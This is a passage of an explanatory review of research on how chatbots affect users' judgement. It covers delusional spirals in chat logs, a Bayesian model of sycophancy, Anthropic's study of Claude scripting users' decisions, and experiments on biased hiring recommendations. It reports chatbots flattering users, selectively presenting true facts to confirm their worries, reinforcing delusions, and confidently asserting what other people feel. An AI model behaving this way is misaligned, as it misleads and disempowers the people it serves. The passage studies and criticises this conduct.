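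Moore and colleagues also looked at which messages tend to follow which. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too, compared with the average across all participants' messages. Because that average pools everyone, the ratio would be high if a few participants engaged in romantic role play with the chatbot for months, even if no single message affected the next. Separating influence from differences between participants requires a model that compares each person with their own baseline and tracks the order of messages.

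### Four paths of influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a model of this kind to 390,447 messages from the same 19 people. The model has four paths: from the chatbot to the user, from the user to the chatbot, from the user to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages. Each path has a strength, β, and a rate of decay, λ.

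The model predicts the log odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. For a message from the user, the prediction is

log odds = user's baseline + (β × z for chatbot to user) + (β × z for user to self)

and the equation for the chatbot has the same form. Here z is the influence that has built up along a path. Whenever the person or chatbot at the receiving end is about to write, the model adds any new delusional messages to z and then lets the total decay:

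new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

The influence halves every ln 2 ÷ λ turns (its half-life), counting only the recipient's turns. Every z resets to zero when a new conversation begins.

The table gives the estimates for an average participant and the effects of one delusional message derived from them. The last column gives the average influence along each path over all the logs. Apart from the half-lives, all figures are in log odds or are directly proportional to them.

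| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect on next message | Effect on second message | Effect on third message | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

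The user's effect on the chatbot starts at 5.68, but the model applies one round of decay before the chatbot's first reply. With a λ of 1.51, that leaves 22% of the effect, or 1.25, which multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5. The chatbot's effect on the user starts much lower, at 1.25, but decays more slowly. It is still slightly smaller than the user's effect at the second turn (0.22 against 0.28), overtakes it after about 2.3 turns, and is larger at the third (0.09 against 0.06).

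At the start of a conversation, the average participant's chatbot has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in any given reply. If the user's first message is delusional, the chance rises to 21%. If the chatbot then endorses the delusion, the chance that the user's next message is delusional is about 16%, compared with 10% if the chatbot does not endorse it.

If the user changes the subject anyway, the chatbot's second reply still has a 21% chance of endorsing a delusion, compared with 9% if its first reply had been sensible. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from the chatbot's own first reply.

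### Why the chatbot's effect on itself dominates

A single message from the chatbot affects its next reply less than a message from the user does (0.95 against 1.25). Over a long conversation, the chatbot's own messages affect it more because their influence decays more slowly and so accumulates. If every message from the influencing party is delusional, z grows until the amount lost each turn equals the amount added, and the influence levels off at β ÷ (e^λ − 1). That limit is about 4.0 for the chatbot's effect on itself, 3.0 for the user's effect on themselves, 1.6 for the user's effect on the chatbot and 0.9 for the chatbot's effect on the user.

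Additions to the chatbot's influence on itself were also more frequent, since 29% of its messages were delusional. Multiplying 4.0 by 0.29 gives about 1.15, close to the average of 1.09 that the researchers found. This influence alone raised the odds of a delusional statement at least sevenfold in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, while users' influence on themselves did so in only 3% of theirs. Once the chatbot's influence on itself had risen, it tended to stay high, and the researchers could still detect this persistence 17 turns later. For the user's influence on the chatbot, they could detect it for four turns.

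Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it. A plausible reason is that the chatbot generates each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies, and a reply that fits them is a more likely continuation than one that takes them back. In public discussion, delusional conversations are mostly attributed to sycophancy, which corresponds to the two paths between user and chatbot in the paper's model. If the paper's estimates are right, a chatbot made less likely to agree with users could still keep repeating a delusion it had endorsed once. The researchers therefore recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

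Starting a new conversation should help, because it removes the earlier replies, but some users worked against this. One person whose logs Moore and colleagues read had asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, and pasted it into one conversation after another. The model doesn't capture this kind of influence because it resets everything to zero at the start of each conversation.

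### The test against a one-way model

To test whether the chatbots' messages helped explain what users wrote next, Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model. In this one-way version, the chatbot still responds to the user and to itself, but the user's delusional messages depend only on the user.

The one-way model fitted the data worse. The usual test statistic, twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, was 2,988. If the missing path made no difference, the statistic would exceed 16.3 only once in a thousand times. But with so many messages, the test would detect even a tiny effect, so the estimated size of the effect is more informative. An increase from 10% to 16% in the chance of a delusional message is modest for one exchange but could matter over thousands of exchanges.

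The test is a version of Granger causality, which Clive Granger introduced in 1969. One series of events Granger-causes a second if the past of both series predicts the second better than the second's own past does alone. In the logs, what the chatbot had said improved predictions of what the user would say, even after accounting for what the user had already said.

Granger causality is weaker than ordinary causation. The falling barometer in Lewis's example may well Granger-cause the storm without causing it, because anyone who watches the barometer can predict the storm better than someone who knows only the recent weather. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unobserved factor could produce the same pattern in the logs. They used prediction because it would be unethical to run the decisive experiment, which would try to draw people into long delusional episodes.

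### How a perfect reasoner can be led astray

A mathematical model can show whether a proposed mechanism would work and which remedies might stop it, though it can't show what happened to these 19 people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she changes her beliefs by exactly the amount the evidence warrants, given her assumptions about where the evidence came from.

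Suppose she is wondering whether a vaccine is dangerous or safe. It is in fact safe, but she begins at 50% for each. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion. The more confident she is that the vaccine is dangerous, the more likely she is to say so.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts. If the vaccine is safe, each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of being reassuring and a 2 in 5 chance of being alarming. If it is dangerous, the chances are the other way round.
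3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, and a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.
4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

In the first round, say she tells the chatbot that she is worried. It finds a study showing no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a severe allergic reaction. The sycophantic chatbot mentions the allergic reaction. She reasons that she would hear an alarming fact with probability 0.6 if the vaccine were dangerous and 0.4 if it were safe, so her belief that it is dangerous becomes

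(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

Her arithmetic is correct and the fact is true. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot chose the fact at random. In the next round she will voice the worry with probability 60% instead of 50%, so the chatbot will have more chances to confirm it.

If both facts had been reassuring, a sycophantic chatbot free to invent facts would have made up an alarming one. One restricted to true statements would have had to reassure her, and her belief that the vaccine is dangerous would have fallen to 40%. But both facts are reassuring only 36% of the time, so a sycophantic chatbot restricted to true statements can still give a worried user an alarming fact in 64% of rounds. An impartial chatbot does so in 40%.

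Likewise, when she says she thinks the vaccine is safe, the chatbot can find a reassuring fact 84% of the time. If it always flatters her, it will show her alarming and reassuring facts equally often when she is about 71% confident that the vaccine is dangerous. Above that level, she will see more alarming facts than reassuring ones, all of them true, and each round will on average take her further from the truth. Starting from 50%, she needs to see only three more alarming facts than reassuring ones to pass that level.

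The researchers count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood, which takes 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)^12, or less than 1%. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that always does.

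When the chatbot could invent facts, the share of catastrophic spirals rose from almost none to half. At the top of the range, its replies contained no information about vaccines, and the user became sure of whichever opinion she voiced first. A comparison chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion, misled fewer users. The feedback between her opinion and the chatbot's replies therefore added to the harm done by the false statements.

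### Truthful chatbots and informed users

Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the risk but did not remove it. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Fact-checking each reply would not catch the bias, because it comes from which facts the chatbot leaves out. A chatbot that searches the web and cites a real source for every claim could still mislead people in this way.

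Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot may flatter her. This informed user knows how it would do so and works out from its replies how often it does. Her risk was much lower at every level of sycophancy. It was still above the impartial baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it declined from 60% upwards, because constant flattery is easy to recognise. When the researchers combined the warning with the truth-only chatbot, the risk was significantly above the baseline once 20% of replies were sycophantic. The truth-only chatbot misled informed users more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

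People can be misled even when they know exactly how someone is trying to mislead them. Chandra and colleagues point to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and that a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without any test, he would convict nobody. The prosecutor may choose which test to run but must report every result honestly. If she chooses one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, the judge convicts 60 people, even though he knows how the test works.

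However, such a judge can't be wrong more often than he expects. He thinks each person he convicts is 50% likely to be guilty, and half of them are. The same logic limits the danger to the informed user. If she understands the chatbot's strategy and starts out 50% sure of the falsehood, at most about 1 in 99 users like her can become 99% sure of it, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The very high risks in the simulations arise only for users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because those users reason ideally from a false assumption.

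A small risk can still matter for a product with very many users. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Real users may also be less able than the ideal user to act on a suspicion. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Their transcripts show that both eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering them but kept spiralling.

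The model leaves out the largest influence that Mehta and colleagues found, that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. Its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so it supports her doubts as soon as she voices them. A chatbot that stuck to its earlier replies would keep defending the old belief for several turns. The simulations may therefore understate how hard it is to leave a spiral.

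### Whether the delusions would have developed anyway

Another view is that these people were already becoming ill, and the chatbot supplied the theme of the delusion without causing it. New technology has often supplied such themes. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and radio and television later featured in many people's delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many people in reported cases of AI psychosis already had mental health conditions. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* adds that nobody knows the diagnoses of most of them.

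If this view is right, many of the chatbots' replies fit the pattern of enabling but made no difference. An agreeable reply may also have done no more harm than a blunt correction, since therapists have found that flatly contradicting a delusion often fails. Mehta and colleagues modelled only the effects of endorsing delusions, so their results do not show what a correction would have done.

The one-way model, which was meant to represent the rival view, fitted the logs worse. But a chatbot's messages could help predict a user's delusional messages in at least three ways without influencing them.

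The subject of the conversation could explain some of the chatbot's apparent influence on the user. The statistical model includes a baseline for each person but not for each conversation. Suppose a man discusses his theory of time travel in one chat and recipes in another. Delusional messages from both sides will cluster in the first chat, so the chatbot's will help to predict his, even if he would have written the same things to a chatbot that disagreed. The model also estimates how the user's earlier messages affect his later ones, which should absorb some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The same clustering could inflate the estimated effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

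Errors in the labels could also produce a false effect. Suppose a user hints at a delusion so indirectly that the labelling model misses it, the chatbot picks up the hint and endorses it, and the user then states it openly. The data would show a delusional message from the chatbot followed by one from the user, so the analysis would attribute to the chatbot an idea that the user already had. In the small test sample, the labelling model missed two of the ten user messages that human raters considered delusional. Labelling errors can also hide real influence, and Mehta and colleagues did not adjust for them in either direction.

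The user's condition may also change during a conversation. Someone who stays up all night in a developing manic episode will probably write more delusional messages as the hours pass. If the chatbot follows the user's lead, it will write more of them too, and its messages may help to predict how the user's condition will develop.

The sample also can't show how often chatbots feed or defuse delusions, because all 19 participants had delusions and most came forward because they believed that a chatbot had harmed them. If a chatbot talked someone out of a paranoid idea in ten messages, that person would have no reason to join a support group, and the researchers would have excluded the log anyway. The sample shows little about how people differ either, since one person wrote or received nearly a third of the messages.

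The logs are better evidence that the chatbots kept delusional conversations going than that they made anyone ill. The labels record what people wrote, which may not reflect how firmly they believed it or how much it disrupted their lives. Mehta and colleagues suggest that prolonging these conversations could itself be harmful. Many healthy people have odd beliefs, and a clinical delusion differs in how much it preoccupies and distresses the person, so a chatbot that repeatedly raises the subject could turn a harmless idea into a serious one. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure it.

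Still, the replies probably affected at least some users. In the randomised experiment by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation with an affirming chatbot made ordinary people surer that they had been in the right in a quarrel. It would be surprising if thousands of affirming messages had no effect on people who were prone to delusions. The logs are not enough to determine how large the effect was.

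A company that planned to make its chatbot less sycophantic could gather better evidence by giving the new version to a random half of its users first and comparing how often long delusional conversations developed in each half. This would not require making anyone ill, since no user would get a worse chatbot than they already had.

### Experiments on simulated users

Until someone runs such a trial, researchers can experiment on language models that play users. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a person with a set level of paranoia who was worried about an incident at work. The other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Over ten turns, greater paranoia in either copy made the other more paranoid.

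*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on real people. The researchers found 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and compared them with people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. To imitate each person, a small model read five of their posts and wrote replies in the same style. The simulated users talked to GPT-5 and two smaller models for 34 turns. Software scored each message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled posts from the first set of forums.

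The average score in conversations with GPT-5 was 0.75 for simulated users from the first set of forums and 0.37 for the others. It rose by about 0.02 per turn in the first group and fell by about 0.01 in the second. The steepest rises came in conversations about whether reality is fake or a simulation, where the chatbots often said that philosophers had taken such theories seriously. That is true, but it supports a delusion when a chatbot mentions it without the arguments against those theories.

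The researchers then told the chatbot the score of the user's latest message before each reply. Its replies became more cautious, and the scores of the first group fell by about 0.02 per turn instead of rising. This happened with all three models. Because the rest of the set-up stayed the same, this comparison shows that a chatbot's replies can change the course of a simulated conversation. The difference between the two groups of users is less informative, because none of the simulated users talked to a person or wrote alone.

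The score is a rough measure. Several of the forums concern depersonalisation, a feeling of being unreal that people usually recognise as only a feeling, so a high score may reflect a message's subject more than any delusion. Shimgekar and colleagues accept that the score may partly track topics, and they make no clinical claims.

A simulated user may also be easier to influence than a person. It is a language model too, so it may pick up the chatbot's tone whichever way that tone shifts. This could exaggerate both the rise in the original conversations and the fall after the change. A real user who dislikes the new, more cautious replies can argue with them, start a new conversation or switch to another company's chatbot.

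## Personal decisions handed to an assistant

People also bring chatbots ordinary personal problems, such as whether to leave a partner or how to answer a hurtful message. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were losing their own judgement. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic and the other two at the University of Toronto.

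An interaction causes "situational disempowerment" if it makes someone's beliefs about the world less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. Values here means lasting principles, as opposed to passing preferences.

### A decision about a forest

The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which would distort her picture of reality. Or she might know the facts but give way during the conversation to pressure to put economic needs ahead of the environment, against her real values, which would distort her value judgement. Or she might know the facts and keep her values, but ask the assistant to write her public comment because she is short of time. If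 the comment misstates her position and she submits it, her action is out of line with her values.

All three can happen in the other direction too. An assistant that persuaded her that worthless scrub was a precious forest would also disempower her, so the definition doesn't favour either side of the planning dispute.

Disempowerment is different from influence. An assistant that corrects her mistake about the forest may reverse her decision without disempowering her. An assistant can also disempower someone without urging him to do anything. If a man is furious with his sister and wants to send her something crueller than he would normally think right, an assistant that drafts it makes it easier for him to act against his own values. Losing a skill is not disempowerment by itself, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have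 GPS.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone deeply values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly. The researchers looked for conversations in which the assistant confirmed doubtful beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or decisions that involved personal values.

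### How often it happened

One version of Claude filtered out conversations where the question rarely arises, such as most requests for code. A more capable version, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations for each kind of potential. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it. The mild and moderate rates are approximate. The last column counts conversations in which the user seemed to have acted on a false belief or regretted an action.

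| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

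Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for harm does not show that harm occurred, and they offer the last column as evidence that in some cases it did. They regard those figures as a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

That would be right if the classifier raised no false alarms. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential for action distortion, and about 270 showed signs that it had happened. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the 13,000, about half of the 270 would be false alarms. The researchers had only a handful of real cases to test the classifier on. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many while they were searching for those cases. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out a 1% error rate.

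The researchers tested the main ratings more thoroughly. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But the researchers deliberately included many severe cases, so the test doesn't show how often the model would misjudge an ordinary conversation.

The overall rates also depend on what people use Claude for. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. If programmers stopped using Claude, the overall rate would rise even if conversations about other topics stayed the same.

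Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe emotional attachment to the AI in 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500. Severe "authority projection", in which users treat the AI as a master, parent or god, was the rarest, at 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were stronger. Among conversations with that potential, signs that users had actually been disempowered increased most with attachment and authority projection. These are correlations, and people in crisis have more decisions to hand over and less energy to make them.

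### Who decided to send the message

The most common form of action distortion was complete scripting, and the clearest examples were romantic. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to write in nearly every message to someone they were interested in. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and timing ("wait 3-4 hours"), and estimated their chances. Users sent the text with few or no changes, then came back for the next instruction. These conversations often ran to 50 or 100 exchanges.

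In another group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. Some felt the words were not their own. Regret is imperfect evidence of disempowerment, because people also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the recipient blocks them. A complaint that the message didn't sound like its sender is better evidence.

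Anthropic argues that Claude did not push these users. They asked Claude for the wording and usually accepted it, so on this view they gave up their judgement voluntarily and Claude went along with it. Claude enabled the messages, in the sense used earlier for the nurse.

The request shows only part of what the user was inclined to do. Suppose a man cancels a date, and the woman he was going to meet wants to reply that she is disappointed. She asks an assistant for help. It tells her to wait four hours and send a breezy joke, and she does. The assistant enabled the reply, since she already meant to send one, but it pushed her into hiding her disappointment, which she hadn't meant to do. Whether it enabled or pushed her therefore depends on whether the question is why she replied or why she used those words.

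The best evidence would come from before the chat. An unsent draft on her phone would show what she was going to say, and a conversation with a friend might too. Her earlier messages to the man would show whether she usually jokes when she is hurt. If she had told her friend that she would not reply at all, the assistant may also have pushed her into replying. What she says in the chat is weaker evidence, especially late in a long one, because the earlier exchanges may have shaped what she wants. Sharma and colleagues had only single conversations, so they could not look at what came before.

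To collect this evidence, researchers could have volunteers draft their messages before opening the assistant. Half would then get an assistant that writes messages, and half one that asks what they want to say. Researchers could compare the final messages with the drafts, and ask a month later whether the messages still sounded like the people who sent them. Writing a draft might make people stick to it, so some volunteers should skip that step.

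Anthropic's argument also assumes that users knew what they were choosing. In many conversations, Claude told users with great confidence what another person was thinking or feeling, which was the most common subject of reality distortion. If someone declares her love because an assistant assured her that it was certain to be returned, she asked for the advice and chose to send the message, but her choice rests on something the assistant could not have known. On Hart and Honoré's account, a decision that rests on misinformation doesn't fully break the chain of causation. Claude may have been doing what these users asked when it wrote the message, while also influencing their decision to send it by how it described the recipient.

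### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested whether one-sided advice changes what people do about a relationship. Besides having 800 people discuss a quarrel of their own, they ran two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's. The four quarrels used came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum, then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel.

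| Experiment | Felt "in the right", compared with those who read criticism | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, human-like or machine-like style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, eight-round live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The 10% drop in the live chat is about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects may be smaller there because people already have firm views about their own quarrels, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

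People also wrote letters to the other person in their own words. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. One possible reason is that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An assistant can thus affect a personal message it didn't write by changing what the sender thinks they should apologise for.

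A warm, human-like style did not significantly change how people judged the quarrel, compared with a neutral style. Labelling the reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not make it less influential. However, the adviser's approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the flattering models as "fair" or "honest".

None of the three experiments included neutral replies, because readers tended to take them as approval. Outright approval is common. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The approving chatbot in the live experiment was set to approve as often as leading commercial systems do.

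### What users approve of, and what training rewards

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They were also 13% more inclined to use the approving model again in the two experiments where the researchers report that difference as a percentage. Because the replies were randomly assigned, approval must have raised the ratings relative to criticism.

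Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. These ratings are harder to interpret because only some users leave them, they apply to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. A user who gives a thumbs up to a well-written message may like the writing or be glad to have someone else decide.

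Approval fell well below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their values. This is partly a result of the measure, which counted expressions of regret as signs, and users who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs up. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave above-average ratings. Developers can therefore use ratings to find some harmful advice, but ratings are a poor way to find cases where users don't realise that anything is wrong.

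The researchers then tested whether a reward model (they call it a preference model) trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour disempowering ones. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, for example by having the user ask what to do, and kept the 360 that most readily drew one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering. The reward model then picked the best answer from larger and larger sets.

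The share of disempowering answers stayed roughly the same when the reward model chose from larger selections. If the model had consistently scored these answers higher or lower than others, their share would have risen or fallen as the selection grew. For example, if half of all answers to a question were disempowering and the model always ranked them below the rest, it would choose one from a selection of four only when all four were disempowering, which happens 1 time in 16.

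This is more encouraging than the users' ratings, which favoured the risky conversations. But it also means that ordinary training on such a reward model may do little to remove a habit of deciding things for people. Training directly on users' approval, as some experiments have done, could strengthen the habit, because a user can approve of a script before she has sent it and found out what happens. Sharma and colleagues suggest building longer-term outcomes into the training.

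Whoever does this will need a better judge. The judge in the test sometimes classified two answers with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on that judge's classifications could learn to add the phrase and still make users' decisions for them.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Sharma and colleagues accept that letting someone else decide is often sensible. They point out that children defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose to give another person authority over them. They also think that protecting someone in an acute crisis should come before protecting their autonomy. In their view, deference becomes disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values.

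This answer works well for the definition but less well for the measurements, because the ratings for value judgements and actions depend heavily on how much the user delegates. A man who writes awkwardly in his second language and asks an assistant to word every message to his girlfriend could get the same rating as someone who no longer knows what he wants to say. But the first man may be expressing himself better than he could alone.

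Other evidence suggests that people don't defer blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with poor justifications. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), whose researchers include Google employees, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots daily. Participants consistently linked their continued use to feeling more capable of doing what they wanted, which often mattered more to them than concerns about accuracy.

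Feeling more capable is a real benefit, but it doesn't show whether people are acting on their own values. The Claude users who had come to believe in conspiracies were also pleased with their conversations. If people keep using a chatbot whose accuracy they doubt, their continued use is weak evidence that they have checked its advice.

### Anthropic's evidence about its own product

Anthropic supplied the conversations, employed two of the researchers and built the model that did the rating. That model was a version of Claude, so it might fail to detect flaws in Claude's conversations that it shares, such as a kind of flattery it would also produce. The company also has an interest in concluding that users give up their judgement voluntarily.

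But several of the results are unwelcome for Anthropic, including the high approval for risky conversations and an apparent increase in disempowerment over time. The researchers published their rating instructions so that others could use them on other chatbots, and they expect the rates to differ between companies. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, included *Who's in Charge?* in its 2026 programme. Outsiders still cannot check the figures, because the conversations are private. Even the researchers relied on summaries written by a model, and they found that these summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

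The increase over time is the least certain of the main findings. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers used conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the share rose over several months instead of jumping when the models came out, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

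A shift towards personal subjects explains at most part of the rise, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could even have raised the rates by making fewer simple mistakes, which would leave fewer complaints among the rated conversations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about basic errors. If the complaints fall to 100 and nothing else changes, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7%, although no more people are getting risky advice. Rating random samples of all conversations in the same way every few months would avoid the bias that comes from users choosing whether to leave a rating.

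## Recommendations and shortlists in hiring and court decisions

Employers and courts often use software to advise the person making the final decision or to filter what that person sees. Companies and lawmakers like this arrangement, usually called keeping a human in the loop, because the person can correct the software's mistakes and be held responsible for the outcome. It protects people only if the person deciding can tell when the software is wrong. Two randomised experiments provide evidence on this, one with members of the public choosing job candidates and one with a judge setting bail.

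### Choosing three candidates out of five

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people in the United States a simulated hiring task. For each job, participants saw a description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Names and student societies on the résumés suggested that two candidates were White and that two others were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. A separate group of raters had checked that these four had similarly good work histories. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. The jobs ranged from usher and housekeeper to nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

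Participants chose without advice in the first round and saw AI recommendations set by the researchers in the next three. Neutral recommendations favoured one White candidate and one from the other group. Severely biased ones favoured both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased ones favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models had when ranking similar résumés, or favoured the other group at that same rate.

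Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured the White candidates and how often participants chose both White candidates, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
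|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favour the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices differed significantly from the AI's only when the AI's bias was severe, and even then they moved most of the way towards the AI's choices. The effect on an individual applicant is smaller than the jump from 49% to 90% suggests, because one interview place always went to the other group. For high-status jobs, severe bias towards White candidates raised a White candidate's chance of an interview from about 75% to 95% and lowered a non-White candidate's from about 75% to 55%.

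In the Brookings Institution article *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue that the experiment shows a serious threat to people's ability to make their own decisions. They assume that participants relied on their own beliefs and values when they chose without advice. But the four candidates were about equally good, so many participants may have had no preference to override, and following the advice didn't mean choosing worse candidates. The bias was also hard to spot in a single round, because an unbiased system that picked two of the four at random would choose both from the same group one time in three. The experiment doesn't show whether a recruiter would pass over a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice.

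The participants may also have been less careful than people hiring a real colleague. They chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original 2,300 rounds. The researchers discarded those rounds, and several hundred more because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526. However, participants' hiring experience made no clear difference to the results.

Distrusting the AI did not reliably protect participants from its bias. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias against White candidates for high-status jobs still reduced the chance of choosing both White candidates by about 45 percentage points. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Perhaps they recognised only the familiar kind of bias. These analyses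 were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the recommendations after the task.

Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

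Real screening models can be heavily biased. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models favoured White-associated names in 85% of résumé-screening cases. It also describes a New York City law that bars employers from using automated hiring tools without an independent bias audit. The experiment supports auditing the tool even when a person makes the final decision, since that person may pass on most of its bias.

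### A risk score that a judge may or may not see

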